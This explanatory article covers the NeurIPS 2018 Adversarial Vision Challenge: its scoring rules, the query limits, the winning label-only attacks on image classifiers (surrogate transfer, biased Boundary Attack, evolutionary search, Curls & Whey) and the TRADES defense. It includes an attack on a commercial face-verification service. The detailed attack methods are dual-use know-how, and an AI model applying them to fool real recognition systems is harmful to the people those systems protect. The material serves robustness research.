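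The organizers announced the challenge on April 20, 2018, and opened it on July 18, when they released the development kit. They closed entries on November 1 and published the results on November 9. NeurIPS (2018) scheduled the winners' talks for December 7.

### What a distance of 1 looks like

The models took pixel values from 0 to 255. The organizers scored an attack by rescaling the original and altered images to a range of 0 to 1 and computing the L2 distance between them, according to the project documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*.

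If an attack changes all 12,288 values by the same amount $c$, the distance is $c\sqrt{12{,}288}$, or about $110.9\,c$. A distance of 1 then corresponds to changing each value by about 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels, which few people would notice.

Brunner and colleagues, who entered the targeted track, tested simple methods against the five leading models with a limit of 1,000 queries. Random guessing with ordinary noise gave a median untargeted distance of 11.15, or about 26 brightness levels per value. The plain Boundary Attack reached a median of 20.2 in targeted attacks, or about 46 levels, and the starting photograph was still clearly visible in their published example. The best score on AIcrowd's leaderboard for *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* is 1.600, or about 3.7 levels.

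### From distances to scores

Let $d_a(s,m)$ be the L2 distance between an image $s$ and the adversarial example that attack $a$ finds for it against model $m$. Let $S$ be the set of test images, $A_5$ the five best attacks and $M_5$ the five best models. The two scores are:

$$\text{ModelScore}(m) = \underset{s \in S}{\text{median}}\; \min_{a \in A_5} d_a(s,m)$$

$$\text{AttackScore}(a) = \underset{s \in S,\; m \in M_5}{\text{median}}\; d_a(s,m)$$

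The organizers scored each model by taking the smallest distance that any of the five attacks achieved on each image, then taking the median over all images. They scored each attack by pooling its distances for every image and all five models, then taking the median. Higher scores were better for models, and lower scores were better for attacks.

The invented example below has three models (P, Q and R), two attacks (A and B) and three images, and all the models and attacks count as the current best.

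| Model and attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, attack A | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| P, attack B | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Q, attack A | 0.9 | 2.2 | 28 (failed) |
| Q, attack B | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| R, attack A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| R, attack B | 0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The smallest distances for model P are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9, so its score is 1.4. It would have scored 2.0 against attack A alone and 1.7 against attack B alone. Its score against both is lower because each attack finds the closer adversarial example on some images. Model Q wins with a score of 2.2, and R scores 0.7.

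Model R labels the first image wrongly even without a perturbation, so under the task's definition the original image is already an adversarial example at a distance of zero. Defenders therefore also had to consider ordinary accuracy, because a model that mislabeled more than half of the unaltered test images would score zero, however hard it was to change its other answers.

Attack A's nine distances, in order, are 0, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0, 2.2, 3.0 and 28. The median is 1.2, which beats attack B's 1.6. Scored by the average, A would have lost 4.4 to 1.6 because of its one failure. Brendel and colleagues chose the median to keep such outliers from deciding the result.

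Some published results from the challenge nevertheless use averages. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which describes the winning defense, gives the mean distance for the top six models, so its figures are not the official scores. It also states that the five attacks used to score models came from the untargeted track. That makes sense because the smallest perturbation that produces a particular wrong label is always at least as large as the smallest one that produces any wrong label.

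A model score, like any measurement made with attacks, is only an upper bound on robustness. A defender could raise it by making the five attacks less effective without making the model more robust. The rules blocked some ways of doing this.

### What the rules allowed and ruled out

For each original image, an attack could query the model with up to 1,000 images of any kind. Each query returned a class number from 0 to 199, and any query past the limit returned an error. The limit was far too low for the Boundary Attack to converge, but it applied only to the model under attack. Entrants could train surrogate models for weeks beforehand and query them without limit, which gave transfer attacks a large advantage.

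Classifiers had to treat each image separately. Otherwise, a classifier could have stored the clean images it received and returned the same labels for slightly altered copies. The organizers planned to check that a classifier's outputs did not depend on earlier queries. The rule also prevented classifiers from detecting an attack by its many nearly identical queries, as a real service could.

Models had to be deterministic, always giving the same input the same label. This excluded defenses that rely on fresh noise for each query but allowed fixed noise, which one of the baseline models used. The rule also simplified scoring, because with a random classifier the same image might be adversarial on one query and not on the next.

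If a model failed to classify a valid image, for example because of an error, the organizers counted that image as adversarial. Detecting suspicious inputs and declining to classify them therefore did not work as a defense.

Models had a time limit of 40 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia K80 graphics processor, not counting up to 100 seconds for setup. This was enough time to combine a few networks, as the winning defense did, but not to run very large collections of them or process each image slowly. Attacks had 900 seconds for every ten images, an average of 90 seconds per image. At 40 milliseconds per query, 1,000 queries take 40 seconds, so if the limit included waiting for the model, an attack had at least 50 seconds per image for its own calculations, minus any communication delays. That was enough to compute gradients on several surrogate models but not to train a new one for each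 image.

Only entrants who released their code could take part in the final scoring. They could keep their methods private while competing, so a defense that depended on secrecy could still win. The release let other researchers later examine the winning models with full access.

If an attack found no adversarial example, the organizers recorded the distance from the original image to a uniform gray one. If that gray is halfway between black and white, the distance is about 28 for a photograph whose values typically differ from the gray by a quarter of the full range. The table above uses this figure. The penalty was large, but the score was a median, so occasional failures hardly affected it. An attack that failed more than half the time would get a gray-image distance as its score.

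To prevent cheating, the organizers ran each model and attack together in an isolated network, where they could communicate only with each other through a limited interface. Employees of Bethge's laboratory and Google Brain could enter the challenge but could not win prizes.

### Choosing the top five

The scoring formulas were circular because the organizers needed to know the five best attacks to find the five best models, and vice versa.

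Attack scores were comparable only if they were computed against the same models. In the invented table, attack A leads attack B by 1.2 to 1.6 when all three models count. If R, the weakest model, drops out of the top group, the median of the six remaining distances is 2.1 for A and 1.8 for B, so B leads even though neither attack has changed.

The organizers kept the top five fixed between evaluation rounds. Entrants could submit up to five times a day in each track, and the system tested each submission against the current top five on 200 validation images. At 1,000 queries per image and 40 milliseconds per query, one test could take 11 hours of GPU time. The organizers had proposed new rounds every two to four weeks but ran only two before the final one.

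In each of these rounds they compared all submissions with one another. Brendel and colleagues calculated the cost of doing this in full for 100 models and 100 attacks:

$$100 \times 100 \times 200 \text{ images} \times 1{,}000 \text{ queries} = 2 \times 10^9 \text{ queries}$$

At 0.04 seconds each, that is 80 million seconds, or about 925 days on one GPU. Amazon had donated $65,000 worth of cloud computing, but that much GPU time would have been a huge expense for a single round.

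The organizers ran an elimination tournament. They tested every model against every attack on only ten images and kept the better half of each. They tested those on 20 images, halved both groups again, and continued until ten models and ten attacks remained. They tested only these against each other on all 200 images. Halving both groups cuts the number of pairings to a quarter, so the later rounds could use more images with much less computation.

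| Stage | Models × attacks | Images | Maximum GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | 100 × 100 | 200 | 925.9 |
| Elimination, round 1 | 100 × 100 | 10 | 46.3 |
| Elimination, round 2 | 50 × 50 | 20 | 23.1 |
| Top ten | 10 × 10 | 200 | 9.3 |

The three elimination stages in the table add up to about 79 GPU-days. Brendel and colleagues give a maximum of 82 for the whole procedure, which leaves about three for cutting the field from 25 to ten. They do not say how many images were used for that step, but ten images would take 2.9 GPU-days, which nearly matches the remainder.

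The saving carried some risk of error, because ten images give only a rough estimate of a model's median distance and a good model could be eliminated early by bad luck. Keeping half the field each time made this less likely for the strongest entries than cutting the field straight to ten would have. After each development round, the organizers rescored all submissions against the new top five and updated the leaderboard.

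The final round used the same eliminations but ended with 500 secret images. It started again from the whole field, so the final top five did not depend on which entries had led during the summer. However, entrants had spent months adjusting their models and attacks to compete against those leaders, so the leaders still influenced the final entries.

### Participation

The challenge drew well over 3,000 submissions, about 2,000 of them models. There were 352 participants in the robust model track, 96 in the untargeted attack track and 63 in the targeted attack track. Some entered more than one track, so there were fewer than 511 different participants overall. Entrants' own accounts vary widely. Brunner and colleagues mention more than 60 teams, while TJUMM mentions more than 400. The top 20 teams in each track as of September 28 each won $250 in cloud computing credits, or $15,000 in total.

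In the 2017 competition, 107 teams (187 people) submitted defenses, 91 teams (153 people) submitted untargeted attacks, and 65 teams (107 people) submitted targeted attacks. Brendel and colleagues do not say whether a "participant" in 2018 was a person or a team. The defense track grew in either case, but the attack tracks stayed about the same size if participants were teams and shrank by more than a third if they were people.

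## The winning attacks of 2018

Because attacks were limited to 1,000 queries per image, the leading teams did much of their work before the first query. They computed promising directions on surrogate models or restricted the search to the kinds of noise most likely to succeed, then used the target model's labels to check and shrink the perturbation. Brendel and colleagues name the top three entries in each attack track, and TJUMM identifies the team that came fourth in both.

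| Entry | Team | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| JeromeR | Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, ÉTS Montreal | 1st | 3rd |
| csy530216 | Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, Tsinghua University | 2nd | – |
| Petuum-CMU | Six researchers from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University | 3rd | 1st |
| ttbrunner | Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, fortiss, Munich | – | 2nd |
| Degurechaff | Yucheng Shi and Siyu Wang, Tianjin University | 4th | 4th |

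The five best scores on AIcrowd's leaderboard for the untargeted track are 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293. The leaderboard doesn't show team names or label the round. The site lists the final results as complete, so these are probably the final scores, in which case JeromeR scored 1.600 and csy530216 scored 1.639. Spread evenly over an image, perturbations of these sizes would change each value by 3.7 to 5.3 brightness levels.

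Brendel and colleagues show, for three photographs, the smallest perturbation that any of the five best untargeted attacks found against each of the three best defenses. The changes are clearly visible in the photographs of a lighthouse and a bus, though too small to mislead a person, and hard to see in the photograph of a parking meter. The targeted perturbations are much larger and contain recognizable pieces of the target class, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza.

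### Eleven surrogates and 22 directions

JeromeR's attack took directions from surrogate models but measured distances on the target. A perturbation that fools a surrogate may be too small to fool the target, or larger than it needs to be, but its direction can still be useful. For each image, the attack went through these steps:

1. Run two gradient attacks on each of eleven surrogates. One takes a single step along the gradient, and the other is an iterative attack called Decoupled Direction and Norm, or DDN.
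2. Divide each perturbation by its length to get a direction $g$.
3. Submit $x + \lambda g$ to the target with a small $\lambda$, increase $\lambda$ exponentially until the label is wrong, then locate the boundary by binary search.
4. Keep the closest adversarial example from the 22 searches and refine it with a Boundary Attack.

The two-pixel image from earlier shows how few queries the third step needs. The original is (0.3, 0.2), and the label changes once the second pixel exceeds 0.45. Suppose a surrogate supplies the direction (0.28, 0.96). Starting at $\lambda = 0.05$ and doubling, the attack gets the correct label at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and a wrong one at 0.4. Repeatedly halving the interval between 0.2 and 0.4 gives 0.3 (wrong), 0.25 (correct), 0.275 (wrong) and 0.2625 (wrong). After eight queries, the attack has found an adversarial example only 5% farther from the original than the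 nearest one.

The search would take about as many queries on an image with 12,288 values, because $\lambda$ is still a single number. At 15 queries per direction, 22 directions would take 330 queries and leave 670 for the Boundary Attack. The attack would need far more if it started from noise, but here it starts from a perturbation that is already small.

The attack needs good directions, but the gradient at the original image is only a rough guide because the boundary curves and the gradient changes along the way. DDN follows those changes. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) presents it as a faster alternative to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has to search on each image for the weight that best balances its two objectives. On handwritten digits, the best weight ranged from $2^{-11}$ to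 $2^5$.

DDN has no such weight. At each iteration it takes a step of fixed length along the gradient, adds it to the perturbation $\delta$, and then rescales the result to a length $\epsilon$ that depends only on whether the previous image fooled the surrogate:

$$\epsilon_k = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{if the previous image was adversarial}\\ (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \tilde x_k = x + \epsilon_k \frac{\delta_k}{\lVert\delta_k\rVert_2}$$

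The gradient steps turn the perturbation toward a better direction while its length $\epsilon$ moves back and forth across the boundary. With $\gamma = 0.05$, one increase and one decrease multiply the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the length slowly shrinks. The attack returns the smallest perturbation that worked.

In tests by Rony and colleagues, DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs in under 10 minutes, or about 0.6 seconds each. Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours, or about 126 seconds each. The challenge allowed an average of 90 seconds per image, so running Carlini–Wagner on eleven surrogates would have been difficult, even though the challenge's images were smaller and faster to process.

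Five of the surrogates were ordinary networks, four had gone through adversarial training with DDN, and two through ensemble adversarial training. *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the notes to Rony and Hafemann's published code, describes the same two directions per model. The attack worked very well without a target class, but in many targeted cases none of the directions led to the required label. The final targeted version came third even though in those cases it returned a training image of the target class, which counts as a success at a very large distance.

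### Three finished images

Petuum-CMU used a simpler attack, which ran three methods from the Foolbox library on a surrogate model: projected gradient descent, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. It then tested the three resulting images on the target model and kept the successful one with the smallest perturbation. In the published pseudocode, the attack makes no further changes to an image after testing it. The pseudocode doesn't specify how large to make each perturbation, so the team's code may have used more queries to choose the sizes.

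The team used a single ResNet-34 as the surrogate for the untargeted track. For the targeted track, it trained a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152 separately and averaged their raw scores. A perturbation that raises the average score for the target class is less likely to depend on features specific to one network, and the team found that such ensembles improved its attacks. The team ran several attacks because the target models seemed to have different weaknesses on different classes of image, so the best attack could vary from image to image.

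It is unclear what DeepFool contributed to the win in the targeted track. Rony and colleagues describe it as a method for untargeted attacks, so it would produce the required label only by chance. The targeted win probably depended on the other two attacks and, above all, on the surrogates, which Petuum-CMU had trained with the method that also won the defense track.

### Why adversarially trained surrogates transfer better

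JeromeR and Petuum-CMU independently found that robust surrogates are better for attacking other models. Fooling a robust surrogate takes a larger perturbation, but the attacker needs a direction that works on the target, and the targets in this challenge were the five most robust models submitted.

A linear example with two features shows the likely reason that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. Suppose the target responds only to feature 1 and changes its label when that feature moves by 0.5. An ordinary surrogate gives the two features weights of 1 and 3, because feature 2 helps it classify clean images even though tiny changes can reverse that feature. Its gradient points mostly along feature 2, which has no effect on the target, so an attacker who follows it has to move a distance of 1.58 to change feature 1 by 0.5. With a robust surrogate whose weights are 1 and 0.2,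 the gradient points almost straight along feature 1, and the attacker needs a distance of only 0.51.

Real networks show the same pattern. The JeromeR team plotted the labels that an adversarially trained DenseNet-161 gives to images around one example. The label changed at a much smaller distance along the gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-101 than along that of an ordinary ResNet-101. One example is weak evidence, but Mądry and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where perturbations transferred from a robust copy of their network lowered its accuracy far more than those from an ordinary copy.

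These results concern robust targets, so they don't establish that robust surrogates are better against every model. Making a surrogate more robust doesn't always help either. Petuum-CMU reported that transfer improved when the surrogate balanced accuracy on clean images with accuracy under attack. A network that often misclassifies clean images has different decision boundaries from an accurate target, and its gradients may point the wrong way. JeromeR could use a mixed collection of surrogates instead of choosing one kind, because a bad direction wasted only a few queries.

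The finding also weakens Brendel and colleagues' claim, made when explaining the purpose of the challenge, that ensemble adversarial training could effectively stop transfer attacks. That may have been true of attacks from ordinary surrogates, but attackers could train robust networks too, and JeromeR used ensemble adversarial training on two of its surrogates.

### Biased random steps

Brunner and Diehl kept the Boundary Attack's random walk and changed how it draws its steps. The original attack changes each pixel value independently, so it is equally likely to move in any direction. Their biased Boundary Attack favors directions that are more likely to succeed, and the challenge entry used two such biases.

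The first bias is toward smooth noise. The attack uses Perlin noise, a computer graphics technique that produces soft, cloudlike textures, so neighboring pixels change by similar amounts. Brunner and Diehl had noticed that the winners of the 2017 competition used denoising and random transformations, which remove fine detail. If a defense averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels, for example, independent noise falls to a quarter of its strength, because the average of 16 independent random values varies only $1/\sqrt{16}$ as much as one value. A smooth pattern that hardly varies within the block passes through almost unchanged.

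In the random-guessing test by Brunner and colleagues, switching from ordinary to Perlin noise cut the median untargeted distance from 11.15 to 4.28. Guessing with Perlin noise reached the top ten of the untargeted track without a surrogate model, but its perturbations, at about 10 brightness levels per value, were still 2.7 times larger than the leaderboard's best.

The second bias uses surrogate gradients. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of a surrogate at the current image and removes the part that points toward or away from the original. What remains is a sideways direction $g_\perp$, like the Boundary Attack's own sideways steps. With $\eta$ for the random direction, both scaled to length 1, and $w$ for the strength of the bias, the attack tries

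$$\eta_{\text{biased}} = (1-w)\,\eta + w\,g_\perp$$

and scales the result to the current step size. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is a poor guide, with only 10% of its length along a useful direction. With $w = 0.5$, the mixture has about 7%, nearly eight times the 0.9% typical of purely random noise. If the surrogate's gradient is useless, about 70% of the step's length still comes from the random part, so the attack slows down but can continue. Following the surrogate's gradient directly, as projected gradient descent does, would offer no such fallback.

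Because the attack tolerated poor surrogates, the team did not train any and instead combined the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 baselines that the organizers had supplied to everyone. Brunner and colleagues distinguished the effects of the two biases by testing three targeted attacks, each using 1,000 queries, against the top five models.

| Attack | Median distance | Brightness levels per value |
|---|---|---|
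| Plain Boundary Attack | 20.2 | 46 |
| With smooth noise | 15.1 | 35 |
| With smooth noise and surrogate gradients | 9.5 | 22 |

Smooth noise reduced the distance by a quarter, and surrogate gradients reduced it by another 37%. Even so, a change of 22 brightness levels per value is easy to see. The second-place team still found it hard to carry out targeted attacks against robust models within 1,000 queries.

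In their later paper, Brunner and colleagues added a third bias, a mask that concentrates changes on pixels where the current image still differs from the original. A targeted attack starts from a photograph of another object, and parts of it, such as a patch of sky, may already resemble the original. Changing those parts at random would only add distance that the attack must later remove. In the ImageNet comparison described earlier, with a limit of 15,000 queries, the plain Boundary Attack succeeded on 33% of images and the version with all the biases on 85%.

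### An evolutionary search in 300 dimensions

csy530216 also ran a random walk along the boundary, but over far fewer dimensions, and adjusted the distribution of its steps as it went. Its attack began with an adversarial example transferred from one surrogate, the ResNet-50 baseline. It then repeated the following steps, where $x$ is the original, $\tilde x$ the current adversarial image and $\mu$ the fraction by which the attack tries to reduce the distance:

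1. Draw a random list $z$ of 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 numbers, with a separate variance for each.
2. Enlarge it smoothly to 40 by 40 pixels, and surround it with zeros to fill the 64-by-64 image.
3. Move $\tilde x$ toward $x$ by the fraction $\mu$, add the noise, and rescale the perturbation so that its length is exactly $1-\mu$ times what it was.
4. Query the target. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image and update the variances.

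Unlike the Boundary Attack, this attack tests the sideways move and the move toward the original with a single query. If $\mu$ is 0.01, each success shortens the distance by exactly 1%.

The enlargement makes the noise smooth, for much the same reason as ttbrunner's Perlin patterns. The zeros confine it to the central 39% of the image, where the main object usually is. A random direction in 300 dimensions typically has about 5.8% of its length along any given direction, compared with 0.9% in 12,288 dimensions. Using fewer dimensions helps only if good perturbations are smooth and central, which the team assumed.

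To choose $\mu$, the attack uses a traditional rule from evolutionary computing, which aims for one success in five attempts. It periodically updates $\mu \leftarrow \mu \cdot \exp(P_{\text{success}} - 1/5)$, where $P_{\text{success}}$ is the recent success rate. If 40% of attempts succeed, $\mu$ is too small and grows by 22%. If none succeed, it shrinks by 18%.

The attack learns which coordinates to vary by a simplified form of covariance matrix adaptation, a standard method for optimizing functions without gradients. The full method tracks how every pair of coordinates varies together. This version keeps only one variance $c_{ii}$ for each coordinate $i$, plus a running record $p_c$ of successful steps, called the evolution path. After each success it updates

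$$p_c \leftarrow (1-c_c)\,p_c + \sqrt{c_c(2-c_c)}\;\frac{z}{\sigma}, \qquad c_{ii} \leftarrow (1-c_{\text{cov}})\,c_{ii} + c_{\text{cov}}\,(p_c)_i^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, and the team set $c_c = 0.01$ and $c_{\text{cov}} = 0.001$. Each success shrinks the old path by 1% and adds about 14% of the latest step. If successful steps move a coordinate up as often as down, the contributions mostly cancel and its variance stays near the starting value of 1. If they keep moving it the same way, the square of the path grows, and later steps vary that coordinate more.

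This learning is slow for a budget of 1,000 queries. If one query in five succeeds, as intended, the attack makes about 200 updates, and the starting variance still has a weight of $0.999^{200}$, or 82%. The transferred starting point and the smaller search space probably mattered more to the challenge score.

### The evolutionary attack on face recognition

In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) published a version of the attack that uses no surrogate and tested it on face recognition systems. The attack starts from random noise to make a system fail to recognize someone (dodging), and from a photograph of another person to make the system confuse the two (impersonation).

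They also proved why the search has to pull toward the original. Suppose an attack adds noise with no such pull, drawn from a bell curve with covariance $\sigma^2 C$, and accepts a step only if it reduces the distance. For large $n$, the probability of success is at most

$$\frac{4\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert \tilde x - x\rVert^2}{\sigma^2\,\lambda_{\min}^2\,n^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $C$, which measure how widely the noise spreads in different directions. In many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the line back to the original, so adding it nearly always increases the distance. The face images had 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values, and Dong and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 1% of the current distance. With equal variances in all directions, the bound is then about 1 in 35,000 per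 query.

The published attack searched over 45 × 45 × 3 = 6,075 dimensions and changed only a twentieth of them at each step, more often choosing those with larger learned variances. Dong and colleagues compared it with the three earlier label-only attacks on 500 pairs of photographs for each task. The table covers dodging attacks on SphereFace, one of three recognition networks they tested. Its figures are typical changes per value, measured in brightness levels and converted from the paper's average squared changes.

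| Attack | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues | 95 | 40 | 22 |
| Boundary Attack | 39 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Opt-Attack | 28 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| Evolutionary attack | 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The evolutionary attack was far ahead at small query budgets, but the Boundary Attack had almost caught up by 100,000 queries. Better search directions saved many queries but didn't change the final result much. At 100,000 queries, the evolutionary attack also found smaller perturbations on the CosFace network than projected gradient descent did with full access to the network. This is partly because projected gradient descent looks for the worst image within a fixed distance rather than the closest adversarial one.

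Tests of the separate parts suggest that the smaller search space was the main improvement. In dodging attacks on SphereFace with 10,000 queries and the full search space, the average squared change was 0.00026 without learned variances and 0.00024 with them. Changing only a few well-chosen coordinates at a time reduced it to 0.00017. The complete attack, which also searched the smaller space, reached 0.000034, a fifth of that. With only 15 × 15 × 3 dimensions, the attack improved quickly at first but ended with relatively large perturbations, because the space was too small to represent the detail in the best ones. The fast early progress made a coarse grid a sensible choice for a contest that stopped at 1,000 queries.

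The method also worked on images other than faces. Dong and colleagues used it to attack an Inception-v3 network on 100 ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 queries per photograph. The typical change was 19 brightness levels in untargeted attacks, compared with 51 for the Boundary Attack, and 30 in targeted attacks, compared with 49.

They also tried the attack on a face-verification service from the Chinese company Tencent. The service returned a similarity score for two photographs, and the researchers reduced it to a yes-or-no answer by treating scores above 90 as a match. On ten pairs of different people, with up to 10,000 queries per pair, the evolutionary attack produced false matches with a typical change of 13 brightness levels. The Boundary Attack and Opt-Attack needed changes of about 33 levels, and the attack of Ilyas and colleagues found no adversarial image within the query limit.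 Ten pairs are too few for a reliable comparison with other services, but the gap between the methods matches the gap in the larger tests.

### Curls and Whey

Shi and Wang's team, which placed fourth, combined transfer with a separate stage for removing unnecessary noise. *Curls & Whey* (Shi, Wang and Han, 2019) describes the method. Its first part, Curls, addresses a weakness of iterative transfer attacks. These attacks repeatedly increase the surrogate model's loss, but the shortest path to the surrogate's decision boundary may be an indirect route to the target model's. Dividing the same ascent into smaller steps soon stops helping, because the path barely changes.

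Curls follows two paths from the original image. One raises the surrogate's loss at every step, as usual. The other first lowers it, making the surrogate more confident in the correct label, and starts raising it only when the target's loss begins to rise. This second path may reach a point where the target's boundary is closer. The attack adds random noise to the image before computing each gradient, which smooths out local features of the surrogate, and steers later rounds in the average direction of earlier successes. After each round, a binary search moves the best adversarial image back toward the original.

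This published version of Curls is not a decision-based attack, because it needs the target's loss to determine when to turn upward. Calculating the loss requires the probability of the correct class, which the challenge did not reveal. The 2018 entry must have used some other rule, but TJUMM's short account of it mentions only a more varied search and the removal of excess noise.

The second part, Whey, needs only labels. It starts with an adversarial image and tries to make the perturbation smaller in two stages:

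1. Group the perturbation's values by size. Starting with the largest, halve all the values in a group, and undo the change if the target then gives the correct label.
2. Set each value to zero with a probability of 1%, again undoing the change if the attack fails. Repeat with new random choices.

On a challenge image, each attempt in the second stage removes about 123 of the 12,288 changes. If the removed changes are typical in size, a successful attempt shortens the L2 distance by about 0.5%, and forty successes in a row would shorten it by 18%.

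Shi and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 Tiny ImageNet images with 200 queries per image, 80 of them for Whey. They also added the parts one by one for one pair of networks, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target. An ordinary iterative gradient attack reached a median distance of 1.33 on this pair, and Curls alone reached 1.31. Adding the binary search lowered the distance to 1.11, the group stage of Whey lowered it to 0.94, and the random stage lowered it to 0.84. Nearly all the improvement in this test therefore came from the binary search and Whey, which use only labels, rather than from the curled path.

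The method also adapts transfer to targeted attacks, where transfer usually fails. Shi and colleagues found that iterative attacks starting from the original image almost never made another network predict the chosen class. Their version blends the original with a photograph of the chosen class and uses binary search to find the blend closest to the original that the attacked model still assigns to that class. The gradient at this blend sets the direction of the first step from the original image. That step therefore uses information about where the attacked model's region for the class lies, which the surrogate alone could not supply.

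Adversarial training made the untargeted attack harder but did not stop it. With an ordinary ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the median distance rose from 1.19 on an ordinary Inception-v3 to 2.06 on an adversarially trained one. The iterative gradient attack's median distances on the same two networks were 1.97 and 2.88.

### How far the winners relied on labels

Brendel and colleagues present the winning entries as much more efficient than earlier decision-based attacks. With 1,000 queries, the five best untargeted attacks came much closer than the challenge's baselines to matching gradient attacks with full access to the model. All the attacks were decision-based in that they received only labels from the target model. But every leading entry also used gradients from surrogate models, either directly or through its starting point, so better use of labels doesn't explain all of the improvement.

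Attacks in the targeted track relied most heavily on surrogate models. Petuum-CMU won the track with an algorithm that, as published, uses labels only to choose among finished images. In ttbrunner's tests, surrogate gradients accounted for just over half of the reduction from 20.2 to 9.5, and smooth noise for the rest. Both biases were assumptions that the team made before the first query, so neither came from the target's labels.

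Labels seem to have mattered more in the untargeted track. If the leaderboard shows the final scores, csy530216 came within 3% of JeromeR using a single surrogate that the organizers had given to everyone, while JeromeR used eleven. Both teams followed the transferred perturbation with a long label-only search. Petuum-CMU, which had excellent surrogates but no such search in its published algorithm, scored 2.124, about 30% worse than csy530216. Other differences between the entries could explain part of this gap, but label-only refinement also brought a substantial gain in the tests of Curls and Whey, with a reduction of 36% after the first transfer.

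The surrogates provided a good starting point. On an undefended ImageNet network, the evolutionary attack without a surrogate still needed a typical change of 19 brightness levels after 1,000 queries. In the challenge, a closely related attack that started from a transferred image probably needed fewer than 4 against the most robust models submitted. The image sizes and data differ, so the ratio isn't exact, but the challenge models should have been harder to attack.

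That start depended on knowing which classes the models recognized and being able to train surrogates on the same photographs as the defenders. Many real attackers lack these advantages. Someone attacking a commercial service, for example, may not know its classes or have similar data. Results obtained without a surrogate are more relevant to such an attacker, including the smooth-noise guesses that reached 4.28 and the evolutionary search on faces.

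## The winning defenses of 2018

The three leading defenses all used adversarial training and standard image classifiers. They differed in which adversarial examples they trained on and in how the loss used them. Brendel and colleagues list them in this order:

| Place | Entry | Networks in the final model | Adversarial examples used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Petuum-CMU | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | Nearby images that change the network's output the most |
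| 2nd | Wilson (Xuefei Ning, Wenshuo Li and Yu Wang, Tsinghua University) | Two ResNet-18s and an Inception-V4 | Gradient attacks on the network itself, plus transferred ones |
| 3rd | JeromeR | One ResNeXt-50 | The closest adversarial examples that DDN finds |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and the challenge's scoring penalized that loss heavily. Suppose a model mislabels 100 of 300 clean images. Those 100 count as distances of zero, so the median over all 300 is only the 50th-smallest distance among the 200 correctly labeled images. The score then depends on images that are fairly easy to attack. If the model mislabels only 60, the median moves up to the 90th of 240. A defender could therefore improve the score by labeling more clean images correctly, even without making any image harder to attack.

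### TRADES: accuracy and stability as separate terms

Petuum-CMU called its method TRADES, for "tradeoff-inspired adversarial defense via surrogate-loss minimization". *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* derives it by dividing a classifier's failures into two groups. In the first, the classifier mislabels the clean image. In the second, it labels the clean image correctly, but its decision boundary is within the attacker's reach, a distance $\epsilon$. The shares of images in the two groups are the natural error and the boundary error, and they add up to the robust error:

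$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Reducing one error can increase the other. In the paper's example, the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has no natural error, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of another stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

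The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{L\big(f(x),\,y\big)}_{\text{accuracy}} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\underbrace{\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)}_{\text{stability}}\Big]$$

The first term compares the network's output on a clean image $x$ with the correct label $y$. The second compares that output with the output on a nearby image $x'$, chosen to make the two outputs differ as much as possible. The second term does not use the correct label, so it could be computed on unlabeled images. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much stability counts. In the stripes example, a very small weight gives the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very large one gives the classifier that always answers "positive".

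The loss used by Mądry and colleagues has only one term, which compares the network's output on the attacked image with the correct label. It has the same value for the two invented networks below, which each choose between two classes.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class, clean image | 90% | 60% |
| Probability of the correct class, attacked image | 60% | 60% |
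| Loss of Mądry and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| TRADES, accuracy term | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| TRADES, stability term (counted from its minimum) | 0.23 | 0 |

Network A is more accurate but less stable than network B. With a weight of 1, A has the lower, and therefore better, TRADES total, at 0.33 against 0.51. With a weight of 6, A's total rises to 1.46 while B's stays at 0.51, so B is better. The paper uses both weights in its experiments. On CIFAR-10, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 cut clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% but raised accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack from 26.5% to 50.6%.

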